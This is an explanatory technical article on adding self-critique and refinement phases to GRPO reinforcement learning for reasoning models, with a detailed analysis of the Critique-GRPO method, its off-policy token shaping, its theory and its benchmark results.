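# Self-critique in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and the cost of two-phase rollouts

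## How outcome-reward training works and where a second phase fits in

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in text before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a question, a program checks the final answer of each, and an update to the model's parameters makes the solutions that passed more likely. Since 2025, researchers have published several methods that add a second phase to this loop, in which the model criticises its first solutions or writes new versions of them. The update then uses this new text too. Researchers hope this will let the model learn from questions it cannot yet solve, on which the ordinary loop makes no progress. The second phase makes each training step longer, because the model must finish writing a solution before it can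 revise it.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing text from a prompt, and a rollout is one complete text sampled from it. Each rollout receives an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) breaks a training step into stages. The policy first samples a group of answers to a question, commonly eight or sixteen. An answer sampled from the question alone is a direct response. During sampling, the software records the probability the policy gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). A checker then assigns each answer a reward, and the software computes the answer's advantage,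 a measure of how much better or worse it scored than the group average. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. To limit how much one batch can change the policy, a clipping rule compares the new probabilities with the recorded ones and typically stops the update from moving them further apart once they differ by about 20%. The next step samples from the updated policy.

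In Proximal Policy Optimization, GRPO's predecessor, a value network learns to predict the expected reward. This second network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that memory by estimating the expected reward from the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Because every answer in the group is to the same question, comparing each one with the average also adjusts for the question's difficulty.

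For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Without division by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages sum to zero, with +1.5 from the two correct answers and −1.5 from the six wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58.

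| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct / if wrong, without division | Advantage if correct / if wrong, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Trainers differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards the update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, with a multiplier equal to the standard deviation if the trainer divides and to its square if not. The multiplier for a question with one success in eight is therefore about 66% of that for an evenly split question with the division, and about 44% without it. Dropping the division removes a known bias towards very easy and very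 hard questions, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it also puts less weight on questions where the model has only just begun to succeed.

### When every answer fails

Now suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and implementations set every advantage to 0 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from this all-failed group. Some versions add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still move the parameters a little but has nothing to do with solving the question. Changing the group baseline doesn't help either. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reviews several GRPO variants and notes that any baseline built from the group's own rewards gives zero advantages when all the rewards are equal.

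If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the answers in a group of $G$ independent attempts are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. For eight answers, this is 10% at $p = 0.25$, 66% at $p = 0.05$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. All-correct groups, which also give no signal, have probability $p^G$. Together the two kinds are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training, and 51.4% of the problems came out all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate 44% for groups of eight on another large collection, Big-Math. Both figures include all-correct groups, so the share of all-failed groups is smaller, and it depends on how hard the questions are for the model. In an extreme case reported by Verma, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps on a task beyond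 the base model's ability.

The waste matters because the policy generates text token by token, which took the large majority of each step's wall-clock time in Verma's runs. It is less clear how much all-failed groups hurt the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance across checkpoints, but a weaker checkpoint fails more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

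Several remedies keep the ordinary training loop. The best known, described in *DAPO* (2025), samples more questions than the batch needs, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Every remaining question then provides a training signal, but generating the discarded answers still uses compute, and the method keeps dropping the hardest questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection and instead gives hard questions more rollouts. Koyluoglu predicts which questions will give mixed results before generating any answers, and reports that DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

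All of these depend on $p$. At $p = 0.01$, it takes 69 answers to have an even chance of at least one success, and as Koyluoglu observes, no way of choosing questions can create a gradient where $p = 0$. But $p$ is the chance of success given the question alone. A second phase can add a failed attempt to the prompt, perhaps with a comment on what is wrong with it, and this may change the chance of success.

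### What a zero leaves out

A second reason to want text in the loop is that answers with different faults can get the same score. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a group of eight answers that all failed a task where the model could run code. Four used up the limit of 8,192 tokens without calling the code interpreter. A fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns and settled on an algorithm with a design mistake. All eight scored 0, although these faults call for different corrections.

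The loss of detail also affects mixed groups. *DeepSeekMath* assigns one advantage to all the tokens of an answer, so a solution with nine sound lines and one mistake is penalized equally on all ten. Over many samples, the sound lines should also appear in correct answers and regain probability, but this is a slow way to isolate the mistake. *DeepSeekMath* also tests scoring each reasoning step, which requires another model to judge the steps.

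A critique is a text that judges a given answer and may identify where it goes wrong. It is a self-critique if the model under training, or a frozen copy of it, wrote both the answer and the critique. A refinement is a new answer written with an earlier answer in the prompt, and often a critique of it too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) drew these distinctions early and separated conditional refinement, which uses the question, answer and critique, from direct refinement, which uses only the question and answer. In one of its examples, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the setting was a video game, and the refinement put the kingdom inside Minecraft.

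### Where the idea came from

Early work on self-critique had little to do with outcome rewards. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on human-written critiques, mostly of summaries, to help people evaluate texts that are hard to judge. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, while small ones gained almost nothing. In a result that has held up, choosing the best of several critiques and then refining did about as well as spending roughly the same compute on eight fresh answers and keeping the best.

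*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no training. It prompted a model to answer, give feedback on its answer, and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The gain averaged about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. On mathematics it was between 0 and 0.2 points, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT responded that everything in the solution looked good. When an outside source could point out that an answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics rose above five points.

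Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, made that weakness their main finding. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after reviewing its own answers once, and 89.0% after a second review. When the experimenters used the known answers to stop the reviews as soon as a solution was right, the score rose to 97.5%, so the trouble was in judging which answers were right. In the same test, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. These are 2023 models, and Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, later found that a range of open-weight models do correct errors planted in their reasoning. However, in that test the model meets the error while it is still writing, before it has a finished answer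 to keep or change.

Critiques also proved useful as training material. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers, had GPT-4o criticise the answers, and trained smaller models to reproduce the critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 57.1% on six benchmarks, against 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own solutions. Both versions were trained on GPT-4o's output, so GPT-4o's strength alone cannot explain the gap. This method is not self-critique, because a stronger model wrote the critiques.

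In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) still name feedback quality as the main bottleneck. They call self-critique circular because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will also lack it as a critic, and they say separately trained critics do better. They also note that the field has no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient.

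Reinforcement learning removes one of these obstacles. Huang and colleagues reasonably discounted the good result they got using known answers, because someone who already has the answer has little need of a model. That objection doesn't apply during training, because the checker already has the answer to every question. The software can select failed attempts and state in the prompt that they were wrong, though the policy still has to work out why.

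### Three choices

The methods with a second phase differ mainly in three decisions, which are largely independent of each other.

One design choice is which answers to criticise or revise. Working on all of them at least doubles the number of rollouts, and much of the extra computation goes to answers that were already right. Working only on failures avoids this. Some methods pick the best answer in the group, which makes sense with a graded score, such as the share of tests a program passes, but is less useful with a 0/1 reward. If any answer is correct, the method picks a correct one, which doesn't need revising. If none is correct, they all tie at zero and the method picks an arbitrary wrong one.

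The designer must also decide whether to update the model on the critique, the refinement or both. A refinement ends in an answer, so the ordinary checker can score it. A critique is harder to score. The trainer can check whether the critique's verdict agrees with the checker's, but a critique can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It can also check whether the refinement that followed succeeded, but a refinement can succeed despite a useless critique.

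The last and least obvious decision is which prompt to use when training on the refinement. Call the question $q$, the first answer $y$, the critique $c$ and the refinement $y'$. The policy generated $y'$ from a prompt containing $q$, $y$ and $c$. The trainer can keep that prompt and adjust the probability $\pi(y' \mid q, y, c)$. The sample then matches its training prompt, but the policy is trained to repair a criticised answer, and a user will normally supply only the question. Any benefit to direct responses has to carry over through the shared parameters. Alternatively, the trainer can remove $y$ and $c$ and adjust $\pi(y' \mid q)$, as in Critique-GRPO (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*). This trains the policy on the task that a later test measures, but $y'$ is now off-policy, because the policy did not sample it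 under the training prompt. It may be very improbable given the question alone, whereas GRPO's clipping rule assumes that the probabilities at sampling and at training are close.

The same choice had already come up in supervised training. Tayal and colleagues describe early work that trained on the revised answer without the critique, and later work that kept the critique in the prompt so the model would learn how a correction follows from it. They also warn that a model trained the second way may come to follow any critique, even a mistaken one.

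### Two phases are not two stages

In ordinary GRPO, each rollout depends only on a question, so the system can generate them all at once. This is a single-phase rollout. In a two-phase rollout, some prompts include texts generated earlier, so the system must finish those texts before it can start on the ones that depend on them. This wait recurs in every training step.

Two-stage training differs from a two-phase rollout in that one training run finishes before another begins from the resulting model. One example would be critique fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and Verma describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1 as alternating between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement-learning stage can be single-phase, so the stages make the project longer, but no answer has to wait for another within a step. The drawback is that critiques collected beforehand address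 the mistakes of whichever model wrote the answers at the time, while a second phase within the step addresses mistakes the current policy has just made.

Reasoning models also backtrack and correct themselves mid-answer without a separate prompt. These corrections are all part of the same rollout, however many there are, so a training step made up of such rollouts is still single-phase.

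## How Critique-GRPO turns a critique into a training sample

Critique-GRPO runs both phases inside a single training step. Zhang and colleagues first described it in June 2025 and revised it for a machine-learning conference in 2026. They kept most of GRPO but changed what goes into the group. Alongside the direct responses to a question, the group can include one refinement as an added training sample. The policy writes this refinement with a critique of an earlier answer in its prompt. The update does not train the policy on the critique's own words, so any improvement in the model's ability to critique is a side effect of training it to answer questions.

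### From question to mixed group

For each question, the policy samples seven direct responses. The checker scores each one as usual, and a critic comments on it.

The second phase uses a longer prompt containing the question, one of the seven answers and the critique of that answer. The instructions are to answer again, correct any errors the critique identifies, reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The policy writes one refinement of each of the seven answers, and the checker scores the refinements as well.

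Only one refinement enters the update. The software picks a correct one if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. The final group contains seven direct responses and one refinement. Zhang and colleagues compare this with plain GRPO on eight direct responses, so both updates use eight answers, although Critique-GRPO may have generated fourteen answers and seven critiques to get its eight.

According to the main text, the second phase runs only for groups in which every response failed. The appendix contradicts this, and the difference affects what the method can learn from.

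### Three kinds of critique

The shortest critique is a verdict of about 7 tokens, "The generated solution is incorrect." The second kind adds the right answer and takes about 15 tokens. A program can fill in both. The third kind, at about 683 tokens, comments on each step of the solution and ends with a verdict, so it needs a model as critic.

In the main runs, the critic is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its prompt contains the question, the right answer and the policy's solution. GPT-4o can still misjudge a solution, so the software compares its verdict with the checker's result and requests a new critique whenever the two disagree. This ensures that the verdict is right but doesn't test the reasons given for it.

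In the self-critique runs, the policy (Qwen3-8B) critiques its own answers. In the stronger of the two versions, the critique prompt still includes the correct answer. In the other, the policy must judge from its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues describe that version as free of external supervision, which implies that the rewards also come from the policy's verdicts. If so, a mistaken verdict makes both the critique and the reward wrong.

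The verdict-only critique contains no more information than a reward of 0. In plain GRPO, that reward affects the parameters after the answer is complete, whereas in Critique-GRPO the policy has the failed answer and the verdict in its prompt while it writes the next attempt. A step-by-step critique can also locate the error and suggest a better method. It can reveal the correct answer too, since GPT-4o is not instructed to withhold it.

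One printed example contains all of this. A sphere inside a cone touches its base and sides, and the sphere's surface area equals the area of the cone's base. The task is to find the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip, and the correct answer is 7/25. In its first answer, the policy used the cone's vertical height in an equation that needs the slant height, got an angle of 90 degrees, and gave the cosine as 0. GPT-4o's critique flagged that equation, recommended the formula for the radius of a circle inscribed in a triangle, and gave the answer as 7/25.

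The refinement first repeated the old derivation. It then tried the recommended formula, again found that the tangent of half the angle was 1, and in the last line used 3/4 instead. The value 3/4 is correct, but nothing in the refinement leads to it. The final answer, 7/25, is correct, so the checker awards 1, and Zhang and colleagues present the case as a successful refinement. The example comes from their preliminary tests, not a training run, but in training the whole text would count as a success, including the wrong derivation in its first half.

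### What one success does to the group

Suppose that all seven direct responses are wrong and the selected refinement is right. The eight rewards add up to 1, so their mean is 1/8. Zhang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{wrong}} = 0 - \tfrac{1}{8} = -0.125, \qquad A_{\text{refinement}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{8} = +0.875.$$

If the eighth text were another wrong direct response instead of the refinement, every advantage would be zero. The one correct refinement makes all eight advantages nonzero, so the update moves the policy toward the refinement and away from the seven failures. If every refinement fails too, the advantages stay at zero and the model learns nothing from the extra work on that question.

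Some copies of the paper print "max" in the advantage formula, although the surrounding sentence refers to the group mean. This must be a misprint, because with the maximum as the baseline, the refinement in the example would get an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 and each wrong answer would get −1, so the method would never reinforce a refinement.

The objective also omits GRPO's division by answer length, which recent work regards as a source of bias, and its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty so that the policy could make large moves towards the refinements.

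### Training under a different prompt

The refinement is off-policy because the policy wrote it with the critique in view, but the update trains it under the question alone. In the cone example, the refinement opens with "Let's revise the solution by addressing the issues identified in the critique". This opening is very unlikely given only a geometry question, because there is no solution to revise and no critique. The definitions of radius and height that follow would be likely under either prompt. The gap in probability between the two prompts therefore varies from token to token, and some of the unlikely tokens are ones that nobody would want the model to learn. The published procedure has no step that removes them.

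The standard way to handle such a mismatch is to weight each token by its probability under the training prompt divided by its probability under the sampling prompt. If a token has probability 0.9 with the critique in view and 0.01 without it, the ratio is about 0.011. The token would then contribute almost nothing to the update, even though the critique helps by making such tokens likely.

Zhang and colleagues use a shaping function instead. They take it from Yan and colleagues' *Learning to reason under off-policy guidance* (2025), which combined reinforcement learning with expert solutions. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy gives to a token of the refinement, with only the question and the preceding tokens of the refinement as context. The shaped value is

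$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1,$$

and this takes the place of the usual probability ratio in the objective. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(p) = \frac{\gamma p}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \log p .$$

The fraction is the gradient weight, which is how strongly the update pushes on the token's log-probability before the advantage is multiplied in. Without shaping, the objective would use $p$ itself, and the weight would be $p$.

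| Probability $p$ given the question alone | Shaped value | Gradient weight with shaping | Gradient weight without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Shaping strengthens the update on tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and weakens it on the rest. The weight peaks at $p = \gamma$, where it equals 1/4 for any $\gamma$. A token with probability 0.1 gets almost three times the weight of one at 0.9, which the model has little left to learn about. Shaping brought the largest single gain in the ablations.

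"Strengthens" here means relative to using $p$ itself. In plain GRPO, a token in a freshly sampled direct response starts with a weight of 1, because its new and old probabilities are still equal. Every token of a refinement gets a weight of at most 0.25, and at $p = 0.001$ the weight is close to zero even with shaping. The function therefore suits text that the policy was unlikely to write but plausibly could have, and it does little for a solution completely unlike what the model would produce.

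The shaped value also no longer includes the probability with which the policy sampled the token, so the update doesn't correct for the change of prompt. The update is closer to imitation, with the policy copying its own best refinement and concentrating on the less familiar parts. In one of their proofs, Zhang and colleagues similarly compare the method to supervised fine-tuning on solutions generated during the run.

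### Why the group has only one refinement

Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of direct responses to refinements from 1:1 to 7:1, and 7:1 gave the best results and stable training. With a larger share of refinements, the policy's entropy rose suddenly late in training and accuracy fell. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a sharp rise makes its choice of words erratic. Refinements can cause this because training on them raises the probability of text that the policy would not have produced from the question alone.

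The paper supports the choice with what it calls an anchor argument. The update can be written as a mixture $(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{direct}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{refinement}}$, where $\lambda$ is the refinements' share of the group. The direct responses are sampled from the policy itself, and clipping limits how far they can move it. The refinements have no such limit, so keeping their share small keeps the whole update near the current policy. Their share is 1/8 at a 7:1 ratio of direct responses to refinements, and 1/2 at 1:1.

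The intuition is sensible, but it doesn't yield the number seven, and the mathematics around it is imprecise. For instance, the text calls the two gradients orthogonal but then writes their inner product as negative, which would mean they partly oppose each other.

The printed objective creates a bigger conflict because it averages the direct responses and the refinements separately, then adds the two averages. Read literally, this would give one refinement the same total weight as all seven direct responses together. Adding more refinements would not change that balance, since their average still counts once, and the anchor argument would lose its basis. A single average over all eight texts fits the argument much better and may be the intended meaning. On that reading, the strongest upward push on a refinement token is 0.875 × 0.25 ≈ 0.22, against a downward push of 0.125 on each token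 of a wrong answer at the start of the update.

### Which answers the policy refines

The main text of the 2026 version restricts refinement to questions whose direct responses were all incorrect, to save computation. The pseudocode in the appendix has no such condition and loops over every response. Earlier versions of the paper also describe the second phase without this restriction, and the table of settings lists one refinement per prompt. It is unclear from these descriptions which rule was used for the reported results.

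The restricted rule loses little of the learning signal. Suppose three of the seven direct responses are right. The group already provides a signal, and adding a correct refinement raises the mean reward from 3/7 to 4/8. The advantage of a correct direct response drops from 0.57 to 0.50, and that of a wrong one from −0.43 to −0.50. The refinement may contain a useful new approach, but the model had already found correct answers without it. If all seven direct responses are right, adding a correct refinement leaves every advantage at zero, so the seven refinements are wasted.

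The rule also determines whether training can penalise a bad refinement. Zhang and colleagues write that their method reinforces good refinements and penalises incorrect ones, but under the restricted rule it cannot penalise incorrect refinements. The software selects a wrong refinement only when all the refinements are wrong. The direct responses have all failed too, so all eight rewards in the group are zero.

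Under the unrestricted rule, a wrong refinement could be penalized, but this should be rare because all seven refinements would have to fail, including those that started from a correct answer and a critique confirming it. If the group contained one correct direct response, the wrong refinement would have an advantage of −0.125.

Even then, clipping would remove most of the effect. The objective multiplies the advantage by the shaped value and by a clipped copy of it, and keeps the smaller product. The paper gives no clipping range, but it builds on the training library verl, whose page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists a default of 0.2. With that default, the clipped copy stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The shaped value never exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and it is below 0.8 for every token with a probability under 0.4.

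Suppose such a token has $p = 0.1$ and a shaped value of 0.5. If the advantage is +0.875, the smaller product is 0.5 × 0.875, which still depends on $p$, so the update raises the token's probability. If the advantage is −0.125, the two products are −0.0625 and, after clipping, −0.1. The smaller is −0.1, which is constant and so has no gradient. As printed, the formula would therefore fail to penalise the unfamiliar tokens in a wrong refinement, the same tokens that Zhang and colleagues say they want to penalise strongly. The clipping doesn't affect good refinements. In practice, then, the refinement serves almost entirely as a positive example, whichever rule the experiments followed.

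### The sample-efficiency argument

The paper also contains a proposition about why critiques should make correct solutions easier to find. It models a solution as a sequence of $L$ steps, each chosen from $S$ options, with exactly one correct sequence. For example, a combination lock with five dials of ten digits has $L = 5$, $S = 10$ and 100,000 combinations.

If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failed attempt rules out only one combination, and finding the right one may take $S^L$ attempts. If a critic also points to the first wrong dial after each failure, we can turn that dial until the critic moves on to the next one, which takes at most about $S \times L$ attempts in total. If the critic also supplies the right digit, about $L$ attempts are enough.

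| Feedback after a failure | Size of the search | Five-dial lock |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Verdict, with or without the right answer | $S^L$ in the worst case, reduced by a constant factor | up to 100,000 |
| Location of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| Location and correct step | $L$ | 5 |

Formally, these are values of the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each result could be a surprise given the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues take the version for language feedback from Xu and colleagues' *Provably learning from language feedback* (2025). For a search of size $d$ and a budget of $M$ attempts, they approximate the chance of success as $1 - e^{-M/d}$. With 1,000 attempts at the lock, the chance is about 1% with reward alone and practically 100% when the critic locates the first error.

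Under the proposition, only critiques that locate the error give the large reduction. The two short kinds give a constant-factor reduction, and even that is doubtful for the bare verdict. According to the proof, both kinds contain strictly more information than the reward, but a verdict of "incorrect" means the same thing as a reward of 0.

Everything in the lower half of the table depends on the critique being right. If the critic points to the wrong dial, the searcher gives up a correct digit and keeps a wrong one, so later attempts start from a worse position. The filter on GPT-4o's critiques doesn't prevent this, because a critique can correctly reject a solution and still blame the wrong step.

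In the cone problem, the critique flagged the right equation for the wrong reason. It said the equation ignores the equal areas, but the actual error was using the vertical height. The critique in another printed example is worse. The task was to maximise an expression in three variables, and the critique first objected to a trigonometric substitution that is valid by the addition formula for tangents. The answer's real gap was a later step that assumed without proof that two angles were equal. The critique gave the correct maximum, 10/3, but never mentioned that assumption. The refinement made the same assumption and reached the same wrong value, 105/32.

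Two examples can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues ran a cruder test, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, and found that entropy exploded and performance dropped. False verdicts are therefore harmful, but the test doesn't measure the damage from a true verdict with a false explanation, which is the kind of error that passes the filter.

The proposition also needs many rounds of feedback, with a new critique after each attempt, but Critique-GRPO has one round per step. Suppose an attempt at the lock has the first two dials right and the third wrong, and the critic points to the third. The next attempt has a 1 in 9 chance of fixing that dial, but the last two are still guesses, so it opens the lock with probability 1/900, compared with 1/100,000 for a fresh guess. The critique helps a great deal, but one round is still much less effective than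 a search with 50 possibilities. Seven refinements of seven different answers don't make up for the missing rounds, because none of them can build on another's result.

A language model also doesn't guess uniformly, although the proof assumes it does. Training has already made sensible steps far more likely than absurd ones, and most problems have several valid solutions. The success rate on a hard question might be 1 in 100, while the lock model would predict a rate many orders of magnitude lower. In practice, then, seven refinements should be compared with seven additional direct responses. If attempts are independent and each direct response has a 1% chance of success, seven of them contain at least one success 6.8% of the time. If critiques raise the rate to 5% per refinement, seven refinements contain at least one success 30% of the time. That gain would be worthwhile but not exponential,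 and its actual size has to be measured experimentally.

Once a correct refinement is found, the policy must still learn to solve the question without the critique. According to another theorem in the paper, Critique-GRPO converges faster than GRPO by the ratio of the two success rates. The proof treats a correct refinement like a correct direct response and counts how often successes occur. It omits the shaping weight, which is close to zero for tokens that the policy would hardly ever write from the question alone. The speed-up could therefore be much smaller where the critique contributed the most.

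Finally, the policy has to follow the critique, and Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes doesn't. They attribute this to a lack of training in refinement, since the update uses the refined text but always removes the critique from the prompt. A later method, GOLF, addresses this by training the policy to answer and refine in the same loop (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*). Its refinement prompts draw on external critiques and on the other attempts in the group, which may contain usable partial ideas. Where correct answers are scarce, GOLF adds the resulting refinements as off-policy samples.

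## What the Critique-GRPO experiments show about self-critique

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 mathematics questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. Five are mathematical: MATH-500, Minerva-Math, OlympiadBench, and the American competitions AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The other three, TheoremQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, extend to science and general subjects. At test time, the model receives the question without a critique and always picks the most probable next token. The main score is the unweighted average of the eight accuracies.

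GRPO updates on eight direct responses per question, while Critique-GRPO updates on seven direct responses and one refinement. Most runs start from Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models. These models' scores are useful for comparing training methods, but the strongest current systems perform far better than either model.

### Questions that GRPO left unsolved

In the first experiments, which used plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B stopped improving at 45–46% on a validation set after about 120 steps, and Qwen3-8B at 65–67% after about 200. Training on eight times as many questions barely changed either peak.

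Zhang and colleagues then had each of the best GRPO-trained models answer every one of the 4,000 training questions four times. Qwen2.5-7B got all four answers wrong on 29% of the questions (about 1,160). For each wrong answer, the model received one of the three kinds of critique and tried again. A question counts as rescued if at least one of the new answers is right.

| GRPO-trained model | Questions failed four times | Rescued by a verdict | Rescued by a verdict and the right answer | Rescued by a step-by-step critique |
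|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques with the correct answer in its prompt. It produced a usable critique for only 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, and 36% of the refinements that followed were correct. Overall, 22% of the wrong answers were corrected, compared with 2% when the feedback was only a verdict.

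The benefit is much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length before these experiments. It left 3.75% of the questions unsolved, or 150 questions. Step-by-step critiques helped it solve 30 of these, and verdicts helped it solve 13. Qwen3-8B-Base, the same model without that earlier training, left far more questions unsolved, and critiques helped it solve two-thirds of them. A critique from GPT-4o therefore seems to help most when the model has many failures that are easy to fix.

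Telling models the right answer hardly helped. Qwen2.5-7B still got 98% of its refinements wrong, so it was not simply copying the answer. Copying is harder to rule out with the longer critiques, which often give the answer and reasons to believe it. When Zhang and colleagues put a full expert solution in the critique, the models tended to write a concluding sentence and the correct answer without working through the steps.

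The study also lacks a comparison with four fresh attempts. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, it will fail four times in a row 81% of the time, and at least one of four more attempts would succeed 19% of the time. The 7% solved after a verdict may therefore be no better than trying again. Fresh attempts are unlikely to explain the 55%, but they could account for a good part of the 20% on Qwen3-8B.

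Zhang and colleagues also examined the checking and backtracking that models do unprompted. They used GPT-4o to assess which behaviours had contributed to correct answers on questions that a model had failed before GRPO and solved afterwards. By this assessment, planning contributed much more than self-reflection. This is weak evidence, because almost any worked solution contains steps that look like planning, and the analysis included no wrong answers for comparison.

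In one example, two acute angles have sines of 0.4 and 0.5, and the task is to multiply the sine of their sum by the sine of the larger minus the smaller. The correct answer is 9/100. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B reversed the subtraction and got −9/100. It then used most of a 6,000-token answer to confirm the result, first with a trigonometric identity and then with decimal approximations. Each check started from the miscopied expression, so it produced the same wrong answer.

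### Scores after training

Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o as critic beat GRPO on each of the three models in the table below. It also beat Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO is the fairer baseline because Critique-GRPO also omits both divisions.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.18 | 42.66 | 47.08 |
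| Qwen3-8B | 63.75 | 64.46 | 68.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.68 | – | 77.60 |

These averages weight every benchmark equally, although AIME 2024 has 30 questions, AMC 2023 has 40 and MMLU-Pro has thousands. A single AIME question changes the overall average by 0.42 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO solved eight more AMC questions than GRPO, which accounts for 2.5 points of its 5.9-point lead. Excluding AIME and AMC, its average lead is still a solid 4.0 points, and it scores higher than GRPO on all six remaining benchmarks.

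The choice of checkpoint adds some uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each model every 20 or 25 steps and recorded its best score, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more. Their validation questions also come from the same five mathematical benchmarks as the test questions.

Another baseline applies GRPO first and then fine-tunes the model on correct refinements, to test whether the refinements need to be part of the reinforcement-learning step. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.15 with this method, about two points above GRPO alone and four below Critique-GRPO. Refining during training therefore worked better than refining afterwards, though the two procedures also differ in ways other than timing, such as the lack of negative examples in supervised fine-tuning.

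### Self-critique with and without the answer key

So far the critic has been GPT-4o. In the self-critique runs, Qwen3-8B critiques its own answers, either with or without the correct answer in the critique prompt.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of all eight | Average without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.75 | 62.92 |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique without the key | 66.09 | 64.65 |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique with the key | 68.13 | 65.00 |

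When both critics could see the correct answer, the self-critique version scored within 0.13 points of the GPT-4o version, so an outside critic was apparently no better for this model than the model itself.

The policy writes the critique itself, but this version of Critique-GRPO puts the correct answer in its prompt. The policy therefore knows from the start whether its solution is right, and if it is wrong, it can work backwards from the answer to look for the mistake. It doesn't have to judge correctness, which is where GPT-4 failed in the tests by Huang and colleagues. GRPO also relies on the correct answer, but there the policy learns only whether each of its own answers passed. The run is a good test of whether a model can turn a known answer into useful feedback, but it doesn't show whether the model can find its own errors without being given the answer.

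The version without the key comes much closer to testing that, and it still scored 2.3 points above GRPO, which had reliable rewards throughout. If the policy's own verdicts also supplied the rewards, this is the most surprising result in the paper, although labelled answers would still have been used to choose the best checkpoint.

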